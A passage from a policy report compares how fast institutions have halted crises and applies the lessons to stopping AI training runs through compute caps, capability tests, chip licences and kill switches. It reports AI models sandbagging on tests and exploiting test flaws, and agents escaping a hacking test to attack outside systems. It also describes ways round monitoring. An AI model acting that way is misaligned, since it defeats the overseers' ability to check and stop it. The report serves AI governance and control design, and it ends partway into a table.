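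COVID-19 eventually met every condition. For the bonds, the outbreak officially began on 31 December 2019, according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond*. By the end of the 12 weeks, cases and deaths had far exceeded the required numbers, according to Artemis, a trade publication. The growth test then delayed the payout. On 9 April AIR Worldwide found that cases in the eligible countries were not yet growing exponentially. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic bonds* reported this finding and put the worldwide death toll at more than 100,000.

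| Date | Days from the official start | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2020 | 30 | The WHO's Director-General declares an emergency |
| 23 March | 83 | The 12-week waiting period ends |
| 9 April | 100 | AIR Worldwide finds that the growth condition does not hold |
| 16 April | 107 | AIR Worldwide's next report finds that all conditions hold |
| 27 April | 118 | The committee divides the money among 64 countries |
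| 30 September | 274 | The last of the money has reached them |

Part of the delay came from how AIR Worldwide measured growth. It compared each week's cases with the next week's and reported three days after the second week ended. The growth condition first held for the week starting on 31 March, but nobody could know this until 16 April. A disease that doubles every four days grows sixteenfold in those 16 days.

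The payout was $195.84 million, the most that the terms allowed for a coronavirus. That averaged about $3 million per country.

### Was the design bad, or only the numbers?

The Center for Global Development pointed out that the Bank's brochure had promised money "within days of an outbreak", yet the terms ruled out any payout in the first 12 weeks. In *The future of pandemic financing*, Conor Meenan, a specialist in disaster finance, thought the growth test had made the trigger slow and hard to understand. The trigger was also fragile, because the bonds might easily have paid nothing if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

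The World Bank responds to criticism that the bonds paid out too late by pointing out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the last condition was met, or 0.62% of the world total. But according to Meenan, 59 of these countries had cases by then, so it was clear much earlier that the crisis would affect many of them. The low count may also have reflected a shortage of tests. The rule that laboratories must confirm a fifth of all cases has the same weakness, since the countries with the fewest laboratories are likely to meet it last.

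Meenan also defends parts of the design. Early case counts fluctuate, so waiting makes the measurement more reliable, and some complicated smoothing is unavoidable. A stricter trigger also pays out less often, which makes the insurance cheaper. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the countries received almost twice that, but the payout from the one pandemic that occurred is little evidence of whether the price was fair.

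GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* makes a better case for the general idea, noting that similar bonds have worked well for earthquakes in Mexico and Peru. Instruments record an earthquake's strength and location within minutes, but the recorded size of an epidemic depends on who gets tested and how quickly governments report it. The Bank dropped its plan for a second round of pandemic bonds and closed the whole facility in April 2021.

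### Easy to measure or close to the danger

The krill rule depends on one total, which the vessels report every five days. The fleet's catch rises at a fairly steady rate, so a straight-line projection is enough to forecast the closing date and make up for the reporting delay. The bonds depended on several quantities from many health ministries, and one of these quantities was a growth rate, which takes at least two measurements to establish.

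The bonds also paid out only when every condition was met, so the payout had to wait for the last one. At CERN, by contrast, the beam may continue only while every connected system gives its permit, so the first alarm stops it. Suppose that six independent conditions each have a 90% chance of being met early enough in a real emergency. The chance that all six are is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each has a 10% chance of being met in a false alarm, the chance that all six are is one in a million. Real conditions are not independent, so the true figures would be less extreme, but each added condition still makes a false trigger less likely and a missed or late one more likely.

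Investors who stood to lose their capital had good reason to want that protection. A krill company loses much less from an early closure, because it can fish again in December. A crude threshold is easier to accept when the measure it triggers is temporary and causes only small losses.

A number that is hard to dispute tends not to measure the danger directly. The krill cap limits the tonnes caught, but the danger is that penguins and whales in particular places will go hungry. AI thresholds based on computing power have the same weakness, because they measure what goes into a model and not what it can do. Measuring the danger more closely usually requires more data and judgement, which take time and give people more to argue about.

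But a rule-maker can sometimes choose a number that tracks the danger more closely without making the rule much slower to apply. The lapsed krill rule used the same catch reports as the cap but added them up by subarea. It would have been about as quick to apply and as hard to dispute as the cap, and it came much closer to protecting the penguins. It failed because it had an expiry date and one member would not renew it.

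## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The krill closure, the LHC's beam dump and the overnight sale of Banco Popular were all quick, and none required governments to vote at the time. Many of the slower measures did require a vote, but voting rules explain less of the delay than one might expect.

In the table, recognition runs from the first sign or report until someone with the power to act took up the matter. Decision runs from then until they adopted a measure, and implementation runs from adoption until the measure took full effect. The starting points are partly a matter of judgement, and other choices would shift some figures by weeks.

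| Case | Recognition | Decision | Implementation | Who could start it | Who could block it | Whom it bound | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | 2 days | 1 day | 4½ hours | US government | Nobody in time | Anthropic | Model back after 18 days |
| OpenAI's escaped agents, 2026 | 12 days | Hours | 9 days | OpenAI | Nobody else | OpenAI's staff | Last known copy shut down |
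| Security Council: Korea, 1950 | 6½ hours | 20½ hours | None | Any Council member | Any permanent member | Nobody in practice | North Korea fought on |
| Security Council: Kuwait, 1990 | Same day | Same day; embargo after 4 days | Almost 7 months | Any Council member | Any permanent member | All UN members | War drove Iraq out |
| Security Council: September 2001 | Same day | 1 day; binding duties after 17 | 90 days to report | Any Council member | Any permanent member | All UN members | Duty to freeze terrorists' funds |
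| Security Council: Libya, 2011 | With decision | 11 days to sanctions, 30 to force | 2 days | Any Council member | Any permanent member | All UN members | Air strikes |
| Security Council: COVID-19 ceasefire, 2020 | 12 days | 100 days | None | Any Council member | Any permanent member | Nobody in practice | No enforcement |
| Security Council: Ukraine, 2022 | At once | Vetoed next day | None | Any Council member | Any permanent member | Nobody | War went on |
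| IAEA: North Korea, 1992–93 | 7 months | 51 days | None | Director General or Board member | No single country | Nobody in practice | Separate US deal in 1994 |
| IAEA: Iran, 2002–06 | 15 months | 26 months | None | Director General or Board member | No single country | Nobody in practice | Referral to the Council |
| IAEA: Iran, 2025–26 | 6 months | 12 days to finding, 15 months more to referral | None | Director General or Board member | No single country | Nobody in practice | Referral to the Council |
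| IAEA: Ukraine, 2022 | At once | 7 days | None | Director General or Board member | No single country | Nobody in practice | Russia took a second site |
| CERN: break with Russia | At once | 12 days to first step, 659 to last vote | 351 days | Council president or five members | Any eight of 23 members | CERN | Cooperation ended |
| CERN: site closure, 2020 | With decision | 4 days | 5 days | Director-General | Nobody beforehand | CERN's staff | Return began after 59 days |
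| LHC beam dump | Depends on sensor | None needed | Under 280 microseconds | Any connected system | Nobody at full beam | The machine | Beam back within hours |
| Fukushima reactor shutdown, 2011 | Seconds | None needed | Seconds | Automatic system | Nobody | The reactors | Cores melted anyway |
| WHO: H1N1, 2009 | 5 days | 2 days | Advice only | Director-General | Nobody | Nobody | Charge of alarmism |
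| WHO: Ebola, 2014 | 146 days | 2 days | Advice only | Director-General | Nobody | Nobody | Over 11,000 deaths |
| WHO: COVID-19, 2020 | 22 days | 8 days | Advice only | Director-General | Nobody | Nobody | Most governments slow to act |
| WHO: mpox, 2022 | With decision | 77 days | Advice only | Director-General | Nobody | Nobody | Declared against experts' advice |
| WHO: Ebola, 2026 | 10 days | 2 days | Advice only | Director-General | Nobody | Nobody | Still spreading in July |
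| Banco Popular, 2017 | About 2 months | One night | Hours | ECB and Resolution Board | Commission, or governments at its request | Owners and creditors | Sold for one euro |
| Iran snapback, 2020 | About 1 year | 30 days, disputed | None | Parties to the deal | Most governments, by ignoring it | Nobody in practice | Claim withdrawn |
| Iran snapback, 2025 | About 6 years | 30 days | At once in law, patchy in practice | Parties to the deal | Nine Council votes and no veto | All UN members | Russia and China call it void |
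| Krill closure, 2025 | Up to 7 days | None needed | Up to 5 days | The catch forecast | Nobody | Fishing fleet | Overshoot of 0.8% |
| Pandemic bonds: Ebola, 2018–20 | Conditions never met | None | None | Numerical conditions | Nobody | Nobody | No payout |
| Pandemic bonds: COVID-19 | 107 days | 11 days | 156 days | Numerical conditions | Nobody | Investors and World Bank | $195.84 million paid |

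### Where the time went

Recognition usually took longest when an official, a company or a rule already had the power to act. In the four WHO declarations where the formal procedure can be timed separately, it took two to eight days, and the time before it ranged from five to 146 days. In most cases where governments had to agree, the decision took longest. These include the COVID-19 ceasefire, both Iranian cases at the IAEA and CERN's break with Russia. The main exception is North Korea in 1992–93, when inspectors needed seven months to build a case and the Board then decided it in less than two months.

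Some of the time listed in the table as recognition was hesitation, when the people with the power to act already had the information and waited. WHO staff knew by the spring of 2014 that Ebola was out of control, and the European governments knew for years that Iran was breaking the deal. Appointing a halt officer would save the custodians the time of a vote, but the officer could still spend days deciding whether to open the procedure.

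Implementation was the longest stage in fewer cases, sometimes unexpectedly. The pandemic bonds were meant to pay out quickly, but it took longer to finish distributing the money to 64 countries than to trigger the bonds.

### Voting rules or shared interests

Shared interests help explain why the same body is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. No permanent member of the Security Council wanted to defend Iraq in 1990 or the attackers of 2001. Voting rules can't explain the variation, because they stayed much the same when the Council acted on Kuwait in a day and when it never acted against Russia. The IAEA Board also needed only a simple majority both times, but it took a week for Ukraine and more than two years for Iran.

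But agreement did not always lead to quick action. Hardly anyone opposed the COVID-19 ceasefire, and all 23 CERN members had deplored the invasion of Ukraine before the CERN Council took its first step. The UN Security Council acted within a day on Korea, despite bitter divisions among its permanent members, because the Soviet delegate was absent.

Rules matter most when countries' interests conflict. Russia and China would have vetoed new sanctions on Iran in 2025. The old sanctions returned only because the snapback rule required a Security Council vote to keep them lifted.

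Research on the Security Council suggests that division among its permanent members hinders it most early in a conflict. Binder and Golub used votes in the General Assembly to measure how far apart those members' general views were. In one of their models, increasing that distance by one standard deviation cut a conflict's chance of reaching the agenda by 33% to 60% during the first 18 days, and had no clear effect afterwards. An emergency in a training run would probably be over within 18 days. Lundgren and Klamberg linked diverging interests in a conflict to more discussion. Both findings could be true, because general distrust could slow the Council even if a government with a special stake in the conflict pressed for a meeting.

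### Ambassadors who know each other

Hardt (2013) offers a different explanation in *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*. She studied all 70 peace operations, excluding fact-finding missions, that four regional organisations began between 1991 and 2009. For each, she measured the time from a UN resolution or the host country's official request to the start of the operation on the ground. She also asked fifty ambassadors in interviews how often they were in touch outside formal meetings.

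| Organisation | Mean response in months | Informal contacts per week | Formal committee meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (AU) | 3.84 | 6.60 | Two a month |
| Organization of American States (OAS) | 4.28 | 6.20 | Two a month |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 4.49 | 6.22 | One a week |
| European Union (EU) | 6.17 | 5.38 | At least two a week |

Every member of these organisations has a veto, so the voting rule can't explain the differences in speed. Money can't explain them either, since the EU is the richest and the slowest. Hardt credits informal ties, because ambassadors who trust each other reveal how far their governments would really go, which makes a compromise easier to find. About 91% of those she interviewed thought their friendships mattered significantly to their decisions, and about half the time they called another ambassador first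 after a crisis, rather than their own capital. One diplomat said the EU's ambassadors met formally so often that "they want to see new faces when they go out in the evenings".

Her best example of speed is the OAS's response in March 2008, after Colombia's army raided a rebel base in Ecuador. Within four days all members, including Colombia and Ecuador, agreed to send a commission to investigate.

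The evidence that friendship is the cause is suggestive but weak. If the EU were no slower than the others, chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. There are only four organisations to compare, and they differ in much besides friendship. The averages are not adjusted for the size or difficulty of the operations. They also combine decision with deployment, so the EU may have lost its extra two months in moving people and equipment. Still, custodians could make sure with little effort that the people on call in each country know one another, which would help in an emergency that leaves a few hours for phone calls, though not in one that leaves three minutes.

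### Did a plan make the difference?

Several of the fastest measures followed a detailed plan. CERN's engineers had wired the beam dump long before any beam went astray, and the Single Resolution Board had a valuation and draft documents ready for Banco Popular. The pandemic bonds also had a detailed plan, but it helped delay the payout. The WHO used essentially the same procedure for H1N1 and for Ebola in 2014, though it responded much more slowly to Ebola. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, but no country has ever requested one. Some fast measures had little apparent preparation. American officials drafted the Korean resolution overnight, and the US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 with little sign of a prior plan.

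The differences in speed more closely match how much control the authority had over the thing to be stopped. Fable 5, Banco Popular, the Fukushima reactors and the LHC beam are the clearest cases in which a measure took full effect within a day or so of the decision or trigger. Each time, the order went to a machine or to a company that the authority could legally compel. The Council acted about as quickly over Korea and Kuwait, but it could only address governments, and the situation in each country changed only when armies intervened.

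Planning may matter more for precision than for speed. The sale of Banco Popular left its branches open and its depositors unharmed, whereas the order on Fable 5 was aimed at foreigners but cut off everyone.

These explanations fit OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 least well, because the company controlled the system and needed nobody's consent, but its staff let the test run.

### What fast procedures do to judgement

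Eijking (2026) warns in *Time frames* that rapid-response procedures can weaken the checks on overconfident experts. The article examines two UN agencies. At the WHO, assessment staff reduce disease reports, media searches and field data to one of four risk levels, from low to very high. The World Food Programme uses drones and a machine-learning tool that cuts the time needed to assess disaster damage from weeks to hours.

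Eijking argues that in both agencies, authority passes from specialists with different views to in-house staff who run the data system. Dissenting assessments tend to disappear when the output is a single rating. The food agency also comes to depend on the companies that supply its drones and communications.

Eijking calls the argument speculative and does not test whether these procedures lead to worse decisions. The WHO's record contains evidence for and against it. In May 2026, the standard Ebola test missed the virus, an example of how a routine check can mislead people in a hurry. But in January 2020, open disagreement among the experts delayed the COVID-19 declaration by a week.

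The warning applies fairly strongly to a shared AI project. A halt officer would probably look at a risk score from monitoring tools the developer built and have no time to ask anyone else. If the tools missed the danger, the officer could be confident that the run was safe when it wasn't.

### Which way the comparison misleads

The famous cases are not a representative sample. The Security Council's quick votes are well known partly because they were unusual, and most of the conflicts that Binder and Golub studied never reached its agenda. Judging governments by these votes makes an AI halt look easier than it would be. The famous cases involving officials and automatic systems make a halt look harder, because disasters like Ebola in 2014 attract inquiries and routine shutdowns do not.

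The peacekeeping figures also make a fast joint halt look harder, because sending troops abroad takes much longer than switching off machines at home. According to the United Nations, even at the highest level of readiness, countries promise only to deploy their units within 60 days of a request. Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021), in *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, measured deployment times for each of 28 UN missions authorised between 1991 and 2015. The median deployment time ranged from one month for a mission in Somalia to over a year for one in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They estimate that requiring parliamentary approval raises the median from four months to six. A halt needs no airlift, and parliaments could approve the power to order a halt when they ratify the treaty.

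Most of these bodies acted on outsiders, whereas custodians would be stopping a project that they own and profit from. They could give orders to their own operator, so a halt would be easier to carry out than the cases suggest. But it would be harder to decide on, because a government loses little by condemning another country's reactor, while a halt would waste its own money and perhaps its lead over a rival. CERN's break with Russia is the most similar case, because the laboratory depended on Russian parts, and that break took 1,010 days.

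Money also affected how fast peacekeepers deployed. Lundgren and colleagues found that countries that spend little on each soldier tended to deploy faster, probably because the UN's payment of $1,428 per soldier per month, which starts when the troops arrive, is worth more to them. Custodians, by contrast, would lose money by acting quickly unless the project compensated them for the time their computers stood idle.

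The number of members, by contrast, should make an AI halt somewhat easier than the table implies. Forethought's project has nine founders, while the Security Council has 15 members, the IAEA Board has 35, and CERN's Council had 23 when it voted on Russia. Binder and Golub suspect that larger groups need more bargaining, which would explain why disagreement among the Security Council's ten elected members slowed it more than disagreement among its five permanent ones.

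The most serious difference is probably in the evidence available. Inspectors could show that North Korea's plutonium did not match its waste, and a laboratory in Kinshasa could identify the virus from Ituri within ten days of the first alert. Nobody can yet test a partly trained model for danger as conclusively, so the recognition times in the table probably make an AI halt look easier than it would be.

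## What could halt a training run automatically

There is no conclusive test for danger, so an automatic halt has to rely on something else that instruments or tests can detect. Recent proposals include four possible triggers: the computing power a run has used, the model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, a security breach or lost contact with a site, and the expiry of a permission that somebody has to keep renewing.

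To compare them, suppose that a shared project trains a model over 100 days with 10²⁷ additions and multiplications, which researchers call floating-point operations (FLOP) and use to measure training runs. That is 10²⁵ FLOP a day, whereas *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the entire training of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, at 3 × 10²⁴. On the paper's assumptions about chip speed, the example run would need about 117,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

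### Total computing power

Inspectors can use the number of chips, their rated speed and the hours they were on to calculate the most computing a site could have done. To find out what the chips actually did, inspectors can measure power, heat and network traffic, read the operator's logs, and rerun some of the logged work to see if the results match. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for all of these methods. Chips can work with numbers of different precision, so the draft closes a loophole by counting operations both as performed and converted to a 16-bit standard, then using the higher total.

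The total rises steadily, so custodians could forecast when it will reach a limit, as officials do with the krill catch. With a limit of 6 × 10²⁶, the example run would have to stop at the end of day 60, and by day 50 everyone would know that ten days remained. If the operator then doubled the number of chips, five days would remain. The custodians would have time to meet in either case. But a compute limit works more as a scheduled check than an emergency stop, because it would halt the run when the total reached the limit, and no earlier, whether or not the run was dangerous.

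An operator could cheat by leaving chips off the register, or by logging training as ordinary use of a finished model. An operator could also split one large run into several that each stay under the limit, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a "Compute Pause Button". Custodians with their own staff at every site would have a good chance of noticing such cheating.

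A fixed limit also goes out of date. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year, so a limit would have to fall by about 9% a month to keep up. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought a sevenfold saving, according to the same research. Another such jump could make a limit useless before anyone revised it.

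### The MIRI draft: a ban and a pause order

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries that stops AI from advancing, possibly for decades. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting computing power instead.

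The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission. The example run would pass 10²² in about a minute and a half and 10²⁴ in under two and a half hours, so the treaty would forbid a project of that size from starting. Its rules for the smaller, permitted runs are more useful as a model for a shared project.

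A country has to report such a run before it begins, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve it in writing. During the run, the coalition's technical body may ask for checkpoints. If it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause of one run or a whole class of runs until it judges that they can safely continue. It doesn't have to ask the Executive Council, where the member governments sit.

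The technical body's Director-General can also change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Director-General could presumably stop a permitted run by lowering the ceiling below what the run has already used. But the Council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto any decision the technical body makes, so either could end the pause.

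Another version of the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such veto. Under *Article III*, the Council has 15 members and decides by majority. If they can't reach consensus on a change of threshold within 24 hours, they vote, and six votes would be enough with the minimum of ten members present. Under *Article IV*, a reported run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes.

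In both versions, officials are authorized beforehand to order a pause, but the order isn't automatic because they must first examine the model and decide that they are worried.

### Testing the model at each checkpoint

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that the project list "tripwire capabilities" in advance and stop training or deployment when a model acquires one, until effective safeguards are in place. The report concerns a project run by the US government alone, but most of its safety rules would suit a multinational one. The project would need to develop demanding tests for these capabilities, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through the whole process of designing and using a biological weapon. Staff would have to report weaker capabilities well before a model reached the level that requires a stop.

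Companies usually promise to test a model again after a set increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the increase as twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. In a run that proceeds at a steady rate, the time between tests keeps growing. If the final test comes on day 100 and the methods don't improve during the run, the previous test falls on day 50 under a twofold rule and on about day 17 under a sixfold rule. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore also wants reports at regular intervals, such as every quarter, though quarterly reports would still be too infrequent for a 100-day run.

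Suppose the project tests the model every week. If the tests never miss, a new capability can go unnoticed for up to seven days, while the run performs another 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the average delay is three and a half days. If each test has an independent 70% chance of catching the capability, the average rises to six and a half days. The custodians can forecast when the run will reach a compute limit, but not when a capability will appear, because capabilities sometimes emerge suddenly and surprise even the developers.

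Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a project tests for ten capabilities every week for 14 weeks, and each test has a 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive during the run is about 76%. Requiring a second positive result would cut this to just over 1%, if the errors were independent. The project could stop training before repeating the test, so the check wouldn't delay the halt.

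### Can anyone trust the tests?

The calculations above assume that the model performs as well as it can. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can detect when people are testing them and can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model does this every time, the misses are no longer independent, and testing more often doesn't help. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger because a test can only find dangers that somebody thought of. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that defining capability thresholds still needs significant work, but see no technical obstacle to defining compute thresholds.

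Events in 2026 give little reason to be more optimistic. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability, so the test caused the emergency. In August, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. A treaty that required a halt only after a clear positive result would have let Astra's training continue.

These problems mostly make low scores less reliable. A model can hide a skill much more easily than it can fake one, so a high score on a dangerous task is a fairly strong reason to halt, while a low score is a weak reason to continue. Models sometimes get high scores by exploiting flaws in the test, but staff can investigate a suspicious success during a pause. If a model hides a skill, they have no suspicious result to investigate.

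One remedy is to put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so that an inconclusive test would count against them. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical teams to present a safety case to a board of experts before training resumes. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting, and hers would include a plan for dealing with sudden dangers. She would require the same at several planned stages, such as before training starts and before staff use the model in their own work, where approval would need a supermajority of the board.

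She admits that nobody may be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models by the time developers can train them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. In a shared project, a halt that began with a false alarm could therefore last indefinitely if current science couldn't meet the condition for ending it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a more modest use for tests. Regulators would lower the compute limit if a new model matched an older one's performance while using less computing power. MIRI's draft has a similar provision. The tests would then help regulators choose the limit, and a missed result would do less harm than if the tests were the only trigger for a halt.

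### Breaches and lost contact

Some signs of trouble can be detected without judging what the model can do. For example, a site in a shared project could count the data leaving the project's network and stop training if the total exceeded a set limit. For the trillion-weight model in the earlier copying example, a limit of 1% of the model's size would be 160 billion bits. A thief would reach that limit in 16 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, or in about 27 minutes if the connection were capped at 100 megabits per second. The count would have to exclude traffic between the project's own sites, which exchange huge amounts of data during training.

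In OpenAI's July incident, agents reached the public internet three days before they began to compromise Hugging Face's systems. A device that shut down the test at the first unauthorised connection could have prevented the attack, if it had detected the connection. It would also have taken the decision away from the staff who let the test continue.

Speed matters most for this kind of trigger because the AI system could spread beyond data centres. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down a system that is still confined to them, but they don't know whether anyone could shut down one that has spread to personal computers. The ideas they list for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, and attacking the infected machines with cyberweapons.

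Losing contact with a site is even easier to detect. The site sends a signal every few seconds, and if several in a row fail to arrive, the other sites stop. The isolated site must also stop by itself, because no order can reach it. The collider's interlock works on the same principle. MIRI's draft has a similar but slower rule. If the technical body concludes that it can't verify what a set of chips is doing, the chips' owner must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that the chips stay off.

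Cables and routers sometimes fail when there is no emergency. If each of nine sites lost contact for more than a minute four times a year, a 100-day run would have about ten false halts. A second, independent link to each site would prevent most of them. In lock-step training, the run would stall anyway when a site dropped out, so a brief halt would add little delay.

These triggers would miss an employee who carried the weights out on a few disks, or a leak slow enough to stay under the limit. The people who run a site's network could also falsify the readings, or keep sending the "all is well" signal after taking over the site.

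### Permissions that expire

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which each chip needs a licence to keep running. The licence covers a limited number of operations or a limited time. When it runs out, the chip shuts down or slows drastically until it receives a new one from a central authority. Someone can bring the licence on a physical device, so the method works even in a data centre with no outside connection. Intel already sells processors with features it can activate in a similar way after delivery.

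The authority could renew licences automatically as long as nothing was wrong. Letting a licence lapse would therefore halt the run, but the authority would need some other sign of danger before it refused a renewal. A lapse would also halt the run without any decision if the people who issue the licences were cut off, overrun or unable to agree.

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify how long a licence would last. If it lasted four hours, the chips could run for up to four hours after a renewal was refused, two on average, and perform up to 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The project would need 600 renewals over 100 days. If one renewal in a thousand failed by accident, the chance of at least one false halt would be about 45%. One-hour licences would stop the run sooner but would need 2,400 renewals, with an expected two or three accidental halts at the same failure rate. Sending each new licence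 well before the old one expired would leave time to try again after a failure.

Attackers could get around these controls by forging licences, stealing signing keys or tampering with the software that counts operations or time. A licence limited by time also needs a clock that the operator can't set back. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, a version that relies on the chips' built-in software could be ready within a year, but a well-resourced attacker might defeat it. A more secure design would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything the chip does. This design needs several years of research. Barnett and colleagues give hardware controls of this general kind their lowest rating for readiness, which means that no working prototypes exist.

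Processors in the sealed design could also pass each other signed records of the operations behind each intermediate result, and stop the run automatically when the total number of operations reached a cap. They could encrypt weights before they leave the chip, so that the checkpoints of a halted run would be useless on other machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that encryption would not prevent misuse by a developer whose own chips can still run the model.

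### Stopping a run or calling a meeting

On 21 September 2026, the President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It asks UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU, according to The Tribune's opinion column *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

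Crossing a threshold under this proposal would not stop a training run, because the call is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. Of the nine founders in Forethought's design, Australia, Canada and Germany signed the call at the start, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea did not. Guterres has welcomed the call. Its trigger is narrower than the "complex global shock" in his rejected Emergency Platform, which may make it easier for governments to accept.

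| Proposal | What sets it off | Effect on a run | Further decision needed to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: ban | More than 10²⁴ operations | The host country must prevent or halt it | No, but the host must obey |
| Scher and colleagues: pause order | Worrying results from monitoring | Pause until the technical body lifts it | Yes, by the technical body |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A tripwire capability, or an alarm from any technical employee | Halt until the project resolves the concern | For an alarm, only the employee's |
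| Al Ramiah and colleagues: cap | The chips' count reaches the limit | Chips stop | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues: licence | No new licence arrives | Chips stop or slow down | No |
| Barnett and colleagues | An emergency | Authorities shut down data centres | Yes, by the authorities |
| September 2026 call | Capability thresholds, not yet defined | None | Yes, governments would first meet |

Only the two chip-based mechanisms are automatic in the full sense, and neither is ready in a form that could withstand a determined government.

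### False alarms, sabotage and unwilling hosts

Too many false halts would make custodians lose patience with the system, and staff might raise the thresholds or ignore the alarms. Keeping halts short would limit the disruption, since ten one-hour halts would take up only 0.4% of the example run's 100 days. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee stop training by contacting one designated colleague, who stays away from the model so that it can't manipulate them. The employee might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and if the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official would be told within several more hours. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people.

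The same limits offer some protection against sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that an employee could halt the run out of hostility and claim to be worried about safety. A project could let employees only request a halt, but she thinks the cautious choice is to let them act at once, since nobody can rule out that a model might escape control within hours. The risk of sabotage would be greater in a multinational project, where some staff might take orders from a rival government.

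Lost contact would probably be the easiest trigger for an outside enemy to set off, since cutting a cable might be enough. A compute limit would be very hard to set off, because the enemy would have to make the project's own chips do more work. The enemy might also cause repeated false alarms to persuade the custodians to switch off the trigger before a real theft. Custodians could reduce this risk by requiring two independent signals for the triggers that outsiders can reach, but they would then miss some real breaches.

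The most serious objection is that the country hosting the machines controls the electricity, the building and the police, and with enough time could probably defeat any device in the racks. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that disable themselves when someone tampers with them. Scher and colleagues warn that current hardware is not secure enough to monitor remotely, and rely on resident inspectors until better chips exist, which may take two to five years to develop. A host can expel inspectors, as North Korea did. MIRI's draft would then allow sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks on the facility (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). But the smaller custodians seem very unlikely to attack a data centre in the United States.

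The other governments would at least have some warning if a host disabled the trigger, since the host could hardly hide it from resident inspectors, and the other sites would stop. Suppose this happened on day 40, when the host had half of the chips and a full copy of the weights. It would still have 6 × 10²⁶ operations to do at 5 × 10²⁴ a day, so finishing the planned run alone would take another 120 days unless it brought in more chips. The other governments would have about four months to put pressure on it, but no protection if the model was already dangerous on day 40.

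## How to make a halt fast without giving one custodian a standing veto

No automatic trigger could yet withstand a determined government, so for now people would have to order most halts. Letting any one custodian order a halt and prolong it at will makes halting fast, but it gives each custodian a standing veto. Requiring five of nine custodians to agree removes that veto but makes halting much slower.

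Halting quickly and preventing a standing veto are conflicting aims when the same rule governs how a halt starts and how long it lasts. The main solution is to use separate rules, so that one or two custodians can start a halt, but it expires after a fixed time unless a larger group extends it. A custodian acting alone can then interrupt the project but can't delay it for long.

### From employees to states

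The model for this is Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that any technical employee can start a pause, but longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where anyone on the production line who suspects a fault can pull a cord to stop the line.

In a multinational project, a custodian would take the employee's role, a second custodian the supervisor's, and a vote of all nine the board's. But the rule for ending a pause doesn't transfer well. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority of the board to resume training, because a restart could do irreversible harm. That is sensible for a board of independent experts, but among nine governments a two-thirds rule would let any four block a restart indefinitely.

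Requiring one particular government's consent would be worse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a related case, in which limits on AI would end only once a global AI project existed. If a particular state had to join that project, it would gain considerable influence over whether the limits stayed in force.

For states, then, training must instead resume unless enough custodians vote to keep it stopped. The checkpoints must also stay unlocked during a short halt, or custodians could block the restart by withholding their parts of the key. However, a run might then restart during a real emergency because governments couldn't agree to keep it stopped.

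Custodians also need a way to deliver the order. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the US President stop a run immediately, but only through a designated person inside the project, because her plan cuts the data centres off from outside networks and so rules out a remote switch. Forethought would give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches, but a switch that works from a foreign capital needs a connection that an attacker might also use. It would probably be safer for each custodian to keep someone on duty at every site, within reach of a local switch.

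### Nine custodians: a worked example

All the inputs in this example are assumptions, because no such project exists to measure.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
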